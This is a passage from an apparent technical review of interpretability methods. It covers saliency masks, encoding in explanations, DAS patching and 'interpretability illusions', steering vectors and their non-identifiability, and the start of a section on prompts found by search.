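m* = argmin over m of [ λ·Σ m(u) − f(x, m) ]

The region that is enough for a confident classification can be very different from the region that must be removed to prevent one. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show both for a photograph of seals. A very small region containing only one seal, including part of a face with whiskers, was enough for over 90% confidence. The region they had to remove to prevent a confident classification was much larger.

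Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing the hidden pixels with a constant colour, random noise or a strong blur, none of which is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green fill may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score for "giraffe". Blurring adds less evidence but also removes less, since a seashore looks much the same when blurred.

### A cat that is still in full view

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6 and the replacement colour has brightness 0.5. A mask value of 0.9 changes the pixel to 0.59, an unnoticeable difference. But a search that sets thousands of mask values separately can coordinate these small changes so that they add up to a large shift in a weighted sum, even though each pixel can move only towards the replacement colour. Dabkowski and Gal give an example in which a classifier confidently recognised a tabby cat until they applied an almost invisible mask.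 This mask hides no part of the cat, so it doesn't explain how the classifier recognises cats.

The damage is easier to see in Fong and Vedaldi's examples. One search, meant to stop a classifier recognising a cup, added swirls along the rim. Another left a pole intact and added sharp marks to the sky. They found that masking with noise or a constant colour causes these artefacts more easily than blurring, because it allows sharp contrasts.

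In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) searched, for each of 1,000 photographs, for a mask that would make a classifier predict the class it had given the lowest probability. The search started from plain grey and could reveal any amount of each pixel's red, green and blue. It succeeded on every photograph with all four classifiers. In one case, the classifier labelled a masked picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, as "limousine" with a probability of 1.

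They then filtered the gradients to enforce a rule. A unit may respond to the masked image only if it responded to the original, and no more strongly:

0 ≤ h(masked image) ≤ h(original image)

This is the rule for units that never go below zero. The success rate fell to 0.2% for one classifier and to zero for the other three, so the false evidence must have come almost entirely from units that the mask switched on or strengthened. The rule would also keep the toy unit's dormant term at zero, but it would not stop a mask from raising a class score by weakening units that count against the class.

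Fong and Vedaldi used simpler remedies. They made the mask coarse, penalized differences between neighbouring values and shifted the mask by a few pixels at random during the search. To check the results, they reduced the masks to plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 photographs with all three replacements. The scores dropped quickly each time. This is good evidence that the masks didn't depend on a quirk of blurring, since such masks should fail with noise.

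They also checked a surprising mask by hand. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They blurred a plain box around each object and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier, perhaps because ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. A plain box, like the traffic light that changed the label from "bee" to "fly", contains no optimized pattern that could fool the classifier.

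Dabkowski and Gal recommend cropping the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the whole selected region. If the rectangle covers a fraction a of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability p, their score is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with p = 0.9 scores about −1.28, and the full image with the same p scores 0.11. The classifier receives only original pixels, apart from resizing, so fine structure in the mask doesn't improve the score.

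### Fixing the area

When the search penalizes masks for size and roughness, the result depends on the penalty's weight, as it did for the toy unit, and nobody has a principled way to set that weight. Suppose the best smooth mask covering 10% of a photograph gives a response of 8, and the best one covering 20% gives 10. If the penalty is 1 for each tenth of the image covered, the totals are 7 and 8, and the search returns the larger mask. If the penalty is 3, the totals are 5 and 4, and it returns the smaller one.

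Fong and colleagues therefore fix the area a in advance and allow only masks from a set M of smooth ones:

m_a = argmax of Φ(x, m), over masks m in M that keep a fraction a of the image

Here Φ(x, m) is the response to the masked photograph. They then increase a until the response reaches a threshold Φ₀:

a* = min{ a : Φ(x, m_a) ≥ Φ₀ }

The mask at a* is the extremal mask. In the example above, a threshold of 8 gives the 10% mask and a threshold of 9 gives the 20% mask. The user still has to choose the threshold, but it now has a clear meaning. Fong and colleagues set it to the score of the unmasked photograph and tried six areas from 5% to 80%.

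During gradient ascent, the mask's area is enforced by a penalty equal to the squared distance between the mask's sorted values and a list with the right number of zeros and ones. With five pixels and an area of 40%, the target list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) has the right total, but its penalty is 0.5 because two pixels are half hidden. The penalty's weight is as high as the computation allows, so that the exact weight hardly affects the result.

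Ordinary blurring would smooth the mask but pull a fully kept pixel below 1. The method instead spreads each pixel's value outwards, fading with distance, and gives every pixel the largest value that reaches it. Kept pixels stay at 1, and no edge is steeper than the fade.

This removes the trade-off between response, size and smoothness, but the result still depends on the strength of the blur, the width of the fade, the threshold and the quality of the search. Fong and colleagues' claim that no smaller mask produces an equally large response holds only for masks smooth enough to belong to M, and only if the search found the true maximum. A smaller set of scattered pixels might produce a response just as large.

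Their main quantitative test is the pointing game, which counts how often the peak of an explanation falls on the object that people labelled. With the VGG16 classifier, extremal masks scored 88.0% on the VOC 2007 photographs, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, and 69.6% for always pointing at the centre. On the harder COCO photographs, extremal masks scored 51.5%, compared with 54.2% for Grad-CAM and 27.8% for the centre.

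These scores show that the masks usually find the object, but not whether they find what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate mask would score poorly. Two other results give more direct evidence about the network. The masks changed when Fong and colleagues randomized VGG16's weights, so they don't simply trace outlines in the photograph. And for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the response never fell as the mask grew towards its extremal size. This regularity would be surprising if the masks relied on unrelated artefacts at each size.

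### Fifty pixels that people can't read

Without a smoothness rule, the part of an image that is sufficient for a classifier's decision can be tiny and meaningless to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) repeatedly masked the pixel in a CIFAR-10 image whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, about 50 out of 1,024. The table shows the results for a ResNet18 classifier.

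| Who classified the images | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | Full images | 95.17% |
| Network trained on full images | Selected 5% | 94.76% |
| New network trained on selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96% |
| Network trained on full images | Random 5% | 10.08% |
| New network trained on random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27% |
| Four people | Selected 5% | 19.2% |

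Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful content. In ImageNet's larger photographs, the pixels that were enough for a confident answer were often near the image's border. The pixels for a pizza traced the plate and the table behind it, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

They argue that these pixels reflect real patterns in the data. The kept pixels have their original colours, unlike those in an adversarial example. More importantly, a new network trained on only the selected pixels of the training images did well on the selected pixels of the test images. If the first network had merely been overconfident about strange inputs, the second should have had nothing to learn. The result held in all six combinations they tried in which the second network had a different design. On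 ImageNet, a network trained on a selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, against about 77% for one trained on full photographs.

However, when shown only the pixels selected with one ResNet18, that network classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, while another copy trained from different starting weights classified only 25.8% correctly. Carter and colleagues conclude that networks can rely on many different patterns in the same images. Most of these selections would look like quirks of one network by the standard that Crawford and colleagues applied to attacks. But the second copy had not been trained on images that were 95% blank, so its low accuracy may be weak evidence about the patterns it normally uses.

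In the table, a network trained on full images scored no better than guessing on random pixels, while a network trained on random pixels scored 51.27%. The pixels therefore contained information that the first network couldn't use. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem, which affects every mask test on a frozen classifier. A drop in the score may mean that the mask removed evidence, or only that the input no longer resembles the training data.

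In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, which trains a new network on the masked inputs before measuring accuracy. The new network has trained on blank regions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain its mistakes. But it can also learn to predict the label from the mask itself.

### Reading the label from the choice of pixels

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so neither feature alone helps predict it. An explanation method has access to both features but may show only one. It shows x₁ when the label is 1 and x₂ when the label is 0.

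| x₁ | x₂ | Label y | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₁ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x₂ = 1 |

A network trained on these explanations will be right every time, because it can ignore the value and check only which feature is visible. ROAR's retraining has this weakness too. A faithful explanation would have to show both features.

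Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. An explanation *encodes* if, for some selections that really occur, knowing that the method chose the set of features v changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows the values a of those features:

P(y | x_v = a, v chosen) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

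In the example, the left side is 1 for the correct label and the right side is 1/2.

Trained explanation methods do this in practice. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied L2X, which trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the label from them. When L2X selected only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. Each image has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so the selector can identify the digit and select a pixel whose position encodes it.

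To detect this, Jethani and colleagues train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen sets of pixels, so that the choice of pixels carries no information about the label. EVAL-X scored 11.4% on the single pixels L2X selected, which is close to guessing. It scored 86.7% on selections from their own method, REAL-X, which also trains its predictor on random selections. Two radiologists who ranked explanations for 50 chest X-rays also preferred REAL-X, giving it an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, against 3.57 for L2X.

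Encoding weakens the argument that Carter and colleagues draw from retraining. Their procedure keeps the pixels that best support the class the first network predicted, so the positions of those pixels may reveal the prediction. The second network might then reproduce the first one's predictions, much as Wallace's classifier did, without learning much from the colours. Its accuracy of 94.96%, almost equal to the first network's, could come from either the positions or the colours. Training a network on random 5% selections and testing it on the pixels their procedure keeps would help show which. Retraining with all the kept pixels painted one colour would also help, because high accuracy would then have to come from the positions.

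Puli and colleagues show that EVAL-X also fails to detect a subtler kind of encoding. For example, suppose the inputs are three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label copies a with 90% probability, and if c is 0, it copies b with 90% probability. An explanation that shows whichever of a and b the label copies, but never c, hides the input that determines which one is shown. ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score, because once the shown feature is removed, nothing left predicts the label.

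EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability that the shown values alone give to the true label. Here the shown value matches the label 90% of the time, but a reader who didn't know why the method chose it would expect a match only 70% of the time, so the score is −0.44. Always showing c encodes nothing but scores −0.69, while showing c together with the relevant flip scores −0.33. Showing both therefore scores best if an explanation may include two features, but the misleading explanation scores best if it may include only one. A tight limit on a mask's area could have the same effect, by leaving room for the object but not for the context that made the object matter.

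Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for any information that the choice of inputs reveals beyond the inputs' values. Estimating that information requires training more models, and they warn that poor estimates can mislead. In one test, a colour on the left of an image determined which of two animal pictures on the right set the label. REAL-X, which could keep only one of four patches, hid the colour in every image, and STRIPE-X detected this.

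### Masks for words and internal features

When a language model chooses words to explain its own answer, the choice itself can encode the answer. Puli and colleagues gave film reviews to Llama 3, each with one adjective describing the writer's day and another describing the film. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model to predict the sentiment and list all the words it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

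*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* masks text directly, combining deletion and preservation in one objective. It replaces words with padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length. Padding is a better neutral replacement for words than any colour is for images, because the model has learned to ignore it. But padding normally comes after a text, not between its words, and during the search a word can be half itself and half padding, which never happens in real text.

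On film reviews, this method agreed more closely with the passages people had marked than other general-purpose methods did, scoring 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.125 for the next best. Without the term that favours connected passages, its score fell to 0.091, but removing the words it selected lowered the model's confidence slightly more (0.535, against 0.518 with the term). In this experiment, favouring connected passages made the explanations look more like human ones without making the selected words more important to the model.

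Researchers also mask internal features. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of GoogLeNet were enough to preserve a class score. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses learned masks to find the smallest set of autoencoder features that must be patched to change a fact in a language model. Patching replaces part of the model's internal state with values from another run. Starting from the same 5,000 records, the masks selected 12,900 features with one type of autoencoder, 2,828 with another and 3,654 with a third. The size of the smallest set therefore depends heavily on how the autoencoder divides up the model's activations, so it can't by itself show how many parts the model uses to store a fact.

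## Do learned directions measure the model's own effect?

Intervening along a direction found by training often changes a language model's output more than replacing the entire internal state that contains it. Such a large effect is weaker evidence that the direction carries the concept researchers are looking for than they have tended to assume. The training objective can produce much of the effect by itself, and some directions work by activating a dormant pathway. It is still unclear how often that happens in ordinary models.

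### Adding a vector or patching a direction

The simplest steering vectors are average differences in activations h, here over N pairs of prompts, one showing a trait (x⁺) and one lacking it (x⁻):

v = (1/N)·Σ[h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) used 50 pairs for each of five traits, including formality and politeness. They steered a model by adding a steering vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations h at a middle layer.

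This calculation does not use the model's outputs. When v is trained instead, as in Subramani and colleagues' work with GPT-2, it is selected for its effect on the output, so that effect is weaker evidence about the model.

Patching replaces part of a model's state with a copy from another run, instead of adding something to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving some of its activations, and copying them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the copied activations probably help it recall where a landmark is.

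DAS copies only one direction, or a few. The run that receives the copy is the base run, and the run that supplies it is the source run. If their states are h_b and h_s, the difference is Δ = h_s − h_b. For a direction d of length 1, the patched state is

h_b + (d·Δ)d

The dot product d·Δ (multiply matching entries and add the results) measures how far apart the two states are along d. The patch removes this difference and leaves the parts of the state at right angles to d unchanged.

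To train the direction, a researcher first works out what the model should answer if the hypothesis is right. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the loss as

L = −(1/N)·Σ log p(cₖ | xₖ, ĥₖ)

where xₖ is the base input, ĥₖ is the patched state and cₖ is the expected answer. Gradient descent adjusts the direction and leaves the model's weights alone. The usual score is the share of new examples on which the patched model gives the expected answer.

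This loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of the expected answer. During training, a larger effect therefore keeps lowering the loss, even after the patch has changed the output as much as actually changing the input would.

### A direction that works through a dormant unit

Makelov and his co-authors built a very small network to show how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

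h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, which reaches it through h₃. The direction h₁ is disconnected, meaning that the output ignores it. The direction h₂ is dormant, because it is zero for every input but would affect the output if something changed it.

Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The states differ by Δ = (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h₃, even though h₃ is still 1. h₁ has no effect on the output, but the difference in h₁ determined how far the patch moved h₂, which no input changes.

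They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find two directions, one in an MLP layer and one in the residual stream, that would each swap the positions of the two names so that the model answered "John". The MLP layer computes 3,072 activations and uses them to write 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on what it writes. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

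The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. A 100% reduction means the model has no preference on average.

| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
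| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the learned MLP direction had a substantial effect, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, as in the small network. Makelov and his co-authors concluded that this direction mainly activates a dormant pathway. They did not reject DAS altogether, since they accepted the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model, partly because further experiments on the mechanism supported it.

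### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information, and say that a well-supported case would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

Their main argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the small network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the value. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

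That calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and his co-authors describe patching along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output then reaches 5. But the supposedly illusory direction leaves a remainder on the same line, so it also gives 5. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which looks better than the 1.8 for h₃. So in this network the test can't show which direction is illusory, with or without rescaling. Makelov and his co-authors call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two kinds of direction swap roles. Evidence for an illusion therefore has to come from real models.

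Wu and colleagues also object to that evidence because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also warn that a 50% fall in log odds can be trivial. A model that goes from 50.5% confidence to 50.25% has halved its log odds without changing its answer. But GPT-2 started from odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, so a 46.7% fall in log odds brings it to about 6 to 1. That isn't trivial, especially since several parts of the model contribute to the same answer.

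Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and his co-authors also trained directions to change a single recalled fact, each on one pair of facts. Such a direction may only have learned to produce the one answer it was trained on, much like the vectors that made GPT-2 write any chosen sentence.

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got nearly the same results, with 70% of answers changed in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. As a control, they trained directions at earlier words in the sentence, where the same procedure changed almost no answers. Even a single direction across 16 earlier tokens changed only 3%. If DAS worked by generally disrupting the model, it should have changed more answers at these positions. The control doesn't rule out a dormant pathway at the last token, where the direction did change answers.

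### Why a part can do more than the whole

In both pairs of results in the table, a direction had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens.

They measure the output by z, the log odds of the source run's answer over the base run's answer. Let w be the gradient of z with respect to the state. If we ignore curvature, adding any small change u to the state changes z by w·u. Patching the whole state adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching along d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

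e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Now split the state into directions d₁, …, dₙ, each of length 1 and all at right angles. Any dot product is the sum of its contributions along such directions, so

e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = w·Δ

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output back towards the base answer.

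For example, if w = (3, −1) and Δ = (1, 1), the whole patch gives 3 − 1 = 2. Patching only the first coordinate gives 3, because it leaves out the second coordinate's contribution of −1.

A tilted direction does even better. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and d lies between them at an angle φ from Δ, then

e(d) = ‖w‖‖Δ‖ cos φ cos(θ − φ)

This is largest when φ = θ/2, halfway between the two, where it equals

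½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the example, that is ½(2 + √20), or about 3.24. The best direction is about (0.97, 0.23), and its patch adds about (1.17, 0.28) to the state. The real change of input moved the first coordinate by only 1, so the patch moves the state too far where that increases the effect, and leaves out most of the change that reduces it. The direction at right angles contributes about −1.24, which brings the total back to 2.

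Patching one direction can have a larger effect than the whole patch even if that direction doesn't represent the concept more cleanly. Here the larger effect comes from the angle between what the input changes and what the output responds to. If that angle is 90 degrees, the whole patch has no effect, but patching the best direction still gives half of ‖w‖‖Δ‖. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this has the same form as the supposed illusion, in which one part of the direction picks up the difference between inputs and the other part affects the output.

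However, comparing sizes doesn't catch every such direction. In the small network above, the direction through the dormant unit changes the output by 4, the same amount as patching the whole state.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output. The input can affect the output only through this state, so replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the input.

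DAS directions trained with the standard loss, which rewards a higher probability of the expected answer, had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When directions were retrained from the same random starting points, with only the objective changed to penalize the squared distance from T, the typical direction's effect was within about 3% of T.

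The size of the gap depends on the angle between the average change in the state and the direction the output responds to. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula for the best direction gives an effect about 3.3 times that of the whole state. The angle, measured before training, predicted to within a few percent the largest effect that training found.

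Testing a direction on new examples, the usual safeguard against overfitting, doesn't remove the exaggeration. On one set of held-out questions, the standard objective still gave effects above T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed T. The angle between w and Δ is much the same for new examples of the same kind, so the exaggeration carries over to them.

No single state inside the network carries all the information, so they compared each direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 places. One example was the word "cherished" in a film review containing the sentence "I cherished it". In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching the whole state at that word had an effect of 0.09T, compared with 0.86T for the learned direction.

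Attention explains most of this difference. A transformer uses attention to move information between tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others. The learned direction increased the attention weight from the last word of the prompt to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their original values, the direction's effect fell to 0.09T. Across all the places they tested, this removed 58% of DAS's total excess over the whole-state patch.

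They also compared untrained directions. Patching along the average difference between states produced 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state, and patching along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between those two produced 2.11 times. The exaggeration therefore depends on which direction a researcher patches, and training with the standard objective tends to find one that exaggerates.

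Training a direction to match the whole-state effect fixes the size of the result but doesn't prove that the direction is right, because many directions can have the same effect. A direction trained to match a number also can't be independent evidence for that number. The sum is exact only when there is no curvature. It describes the last state well, but inside the network DAS sometimes exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention.

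### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

A dormant pathway activates only in a state that natural inputs don't produce. Grant and colleagues found that average-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS all move activations away from their natural distribution. An experiment that does this isn't necessarily misleading, because the output stays the same if later layers don't use the part of the state that changed. In the small network, for example, changing h₁ from 1 to 100 doesn't change y.

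They call a departure *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway and so undermines the claim the researcher wants to make. Whether it undermines the claim depends on what the claim is. The vector needs to use the model's normal mechanism if the researcher wants to explain the model's usual answers, but not if they only want to show that the vector can control an answer.

Their worked example shows that a vector can activate a silent unit even if nobody optimized it. A state has four numbers, and one of the network's hidden units computes

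max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. This unit alone changes the network's answer to A, even though it outputs zero on every real example of A.

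The same vector also changes the answer for the other class-B state, but through a different unit, one that is active on real examples of A. So one steering vector can work through the normal mechanism on one input and through a hidden pathway on another, and an average success rate wouldn't show the difference.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states close to the average natural state with the same meaning. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced how far patched states departed from natural ones without lowering accuracy. They warn that a hidden pathway can still be active when the departure is smaller, and later experiments support this.

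### Planting pathways that DAS can find

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each new unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers, but a patch that pushes the state a little too far along u will activate it. To find out whether a successful patch depended on these pathways, they switched them off and ran the patch again.

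One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, it mostly used the planted pathways. In the three designs where individual units showed unusual activity, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers in 81–100% of DAS's successes. This happened because the objective rewards any route that makes the expected answer likely, whether or not it is the model's own mechanism.

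The result depended on the task and the model. For choosing between "is" and "are", DAS relied on the pathways in at most 7% of its successes in GPT-2, but in 47–76% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen also made their pathways easy to exploit, since a small overshoot noticeably changed the answer. Their experiment shows what DAS does when an easy hidden pathway exists, but it did not measure how often training creates one.

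Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from natural states could identify wrong-mechanism successes, meaning those that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the "he" or "she" task, distance to the nearest natural state scored only 0.21 to 0.46, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. They suggest that the planted pathways let small changes to the state change the decision, while the normal mechanism often needed larger ones.

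Their own detector measures how much a patch's effect depends on pushing later units outside their natural range. It records the range of each later unit's activation on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, forces every unit back into that range after the patch, and divides the resulting drop in margin by the model's typical margin. If the margin is 6 with the patch alone and 1 with the units forced back into range, and the typical margin is 4, the score is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. Where individual units left their natural range, the main version of this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

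In GPT-2, they could also steer DAS away from the pathways by penalizing unusual activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that mainly used a pathway fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty didn't help much when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its remaining successes still used a planted pathway.

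### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen found very little of this in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models. At most 0.8% of the successful standard patches, including those from DAS, had a detector score above 1. Even when they barred DAS from using either the direction it normally found or the main direction of natural variation, none of its 2,232 successful patches in the larger Pythia model scored above 1.

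In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of DAS's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task scored above 1 when Liu and Chen restricted it in this way. A slightly tighter restriction gave 47 out of 155. All of these cases came from patches at the last token. The patches had pushed normally active units outside their usual range, so the cases don't look like silent units becoming active. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows which mechanism a correct patch would have used.

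The detector missed almost all of the wrong-mechanism successes in one planted design, where every unit stayed within its natural range and only the combination of activations was unusual. A score above 1 caught at most 2.6% of them, compared with 80–94% in the designs with visible units. Versions that also check combinations did better in some models, but on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B, none was reliably better than guessing.

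It also checks only MLP units at the last token, so it misses pathways that run through attention or other tokens. This is a serious limitation because attention accounts for much of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. At 4,300 places in their six smaller models, the learned direction had a significant positive effect and patching the whole state did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, and about three quarters of the total effect disappeared when they held attention fixed. The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that standard patches in GPT-2 and Pythia rarely push single units far outside their range on these tasks, but weak evidence that the patches use the model's normal mechanism.

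### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that works through the normal mechanism may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath write the first-order change in the output as αJv, where J is the matrix of gradients from the steered layer to the output. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing that anyone could observe in the output. So the behaviour of a steered model can't determine which vector the model itself uses, if it uses a single vector at all. The forum post that found more than 800 different vectors for writing code is a striking example.

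When a researcher adds a vector to the state, any component that later layers don't use has no effect. A patch instead moves the state by (d·Δ)d. An unused component of d contributes to d·Δ, so it can still determine how far the patch moves the other components. In the small network, h₁ activated h₂ this way.

The proof is limited because J differs from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are fully equivalent only if later layers don't respond to the difference between them on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea by adding random vectors at right angles to their steering vectors in a Llama model and a Qwen model. With ten random vectors for each trait, the scores changed by about 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the cutoff of 0.2 they had chosen for a negligible change. With 50 random vectors, the average change was above 0.2 for sentiment in both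 models and for politeness in Llama.

They also compared average-difference vectors with vectors along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but the steered outputs got similar scores. They take this as strong evidence of equivalence. But similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much, so we can conclude little from the comparison without knowing the size of each vector's effect.

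### Sharp directions and curved paths

All the first-order results ignore curvature, which can reverse the effect of a steering vector. Suppose a vector changes a behaviour score by a − 50b², where a and b are its components along two directions. If a = 1, the score rises by 1 when b = 0 but falls by 1 when b = 0.2, even though b then accounts for less than 4% of the vector's squared length.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found something similar in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They identified the 15 directions along which a behaviour score curved most strongly. An average-difference vector typically had only 1–5% of its squared length along these directions. But steering with that part alone pushed the behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of prompts, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing it improved the models' text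 in all 25 settings tested.

A model may still represent a concept when steering fails, because a small component of the steering vector could be cancelling the effect of the rest. In the same experiments, some of the sensitive directions made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the original vector was meant to strengthen refusal.

Another approach is to move the activations along a curve instead of a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order. If the loop were a perfect circle with evenly spaced days, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be much closer to the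 centre than to any day.

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the straight line, the model's probabilities jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and in some tasks they shifted to unrelated words. When they steered along the loop, the answers went from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. They also ran the experiment in reverse. They optimized the activations to make the outputs follow the model's natural pattern, and the optimized path traced the curve of the natural states.

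The standard DAS objective rewards only the expected answer, but an optimized intervention can stay close to natural states if its objective rewards natural outputs at every step. This method needs a concept with a known order, such as days, months, letters or ages, and would be harder to apply to a trait like honesty.

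## Do prompts found by search show real tendencies?

A prompt found by search does not directly edit a model's weights or activations, so the model would respond the same way to a user who typed the same words. The behaviour is therefore real in a sense that many steered states are not. Showing that it is a tendency is harder, because the prompt was selected for its effect, usually with a judge that makes mistakes.

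### From garbled strings to ordinary sentences

In their 2023 work on auditing, Jones and colleagues searched for a prompt x and an output o together:

maximize φ(x, o), subject to f(x) = o

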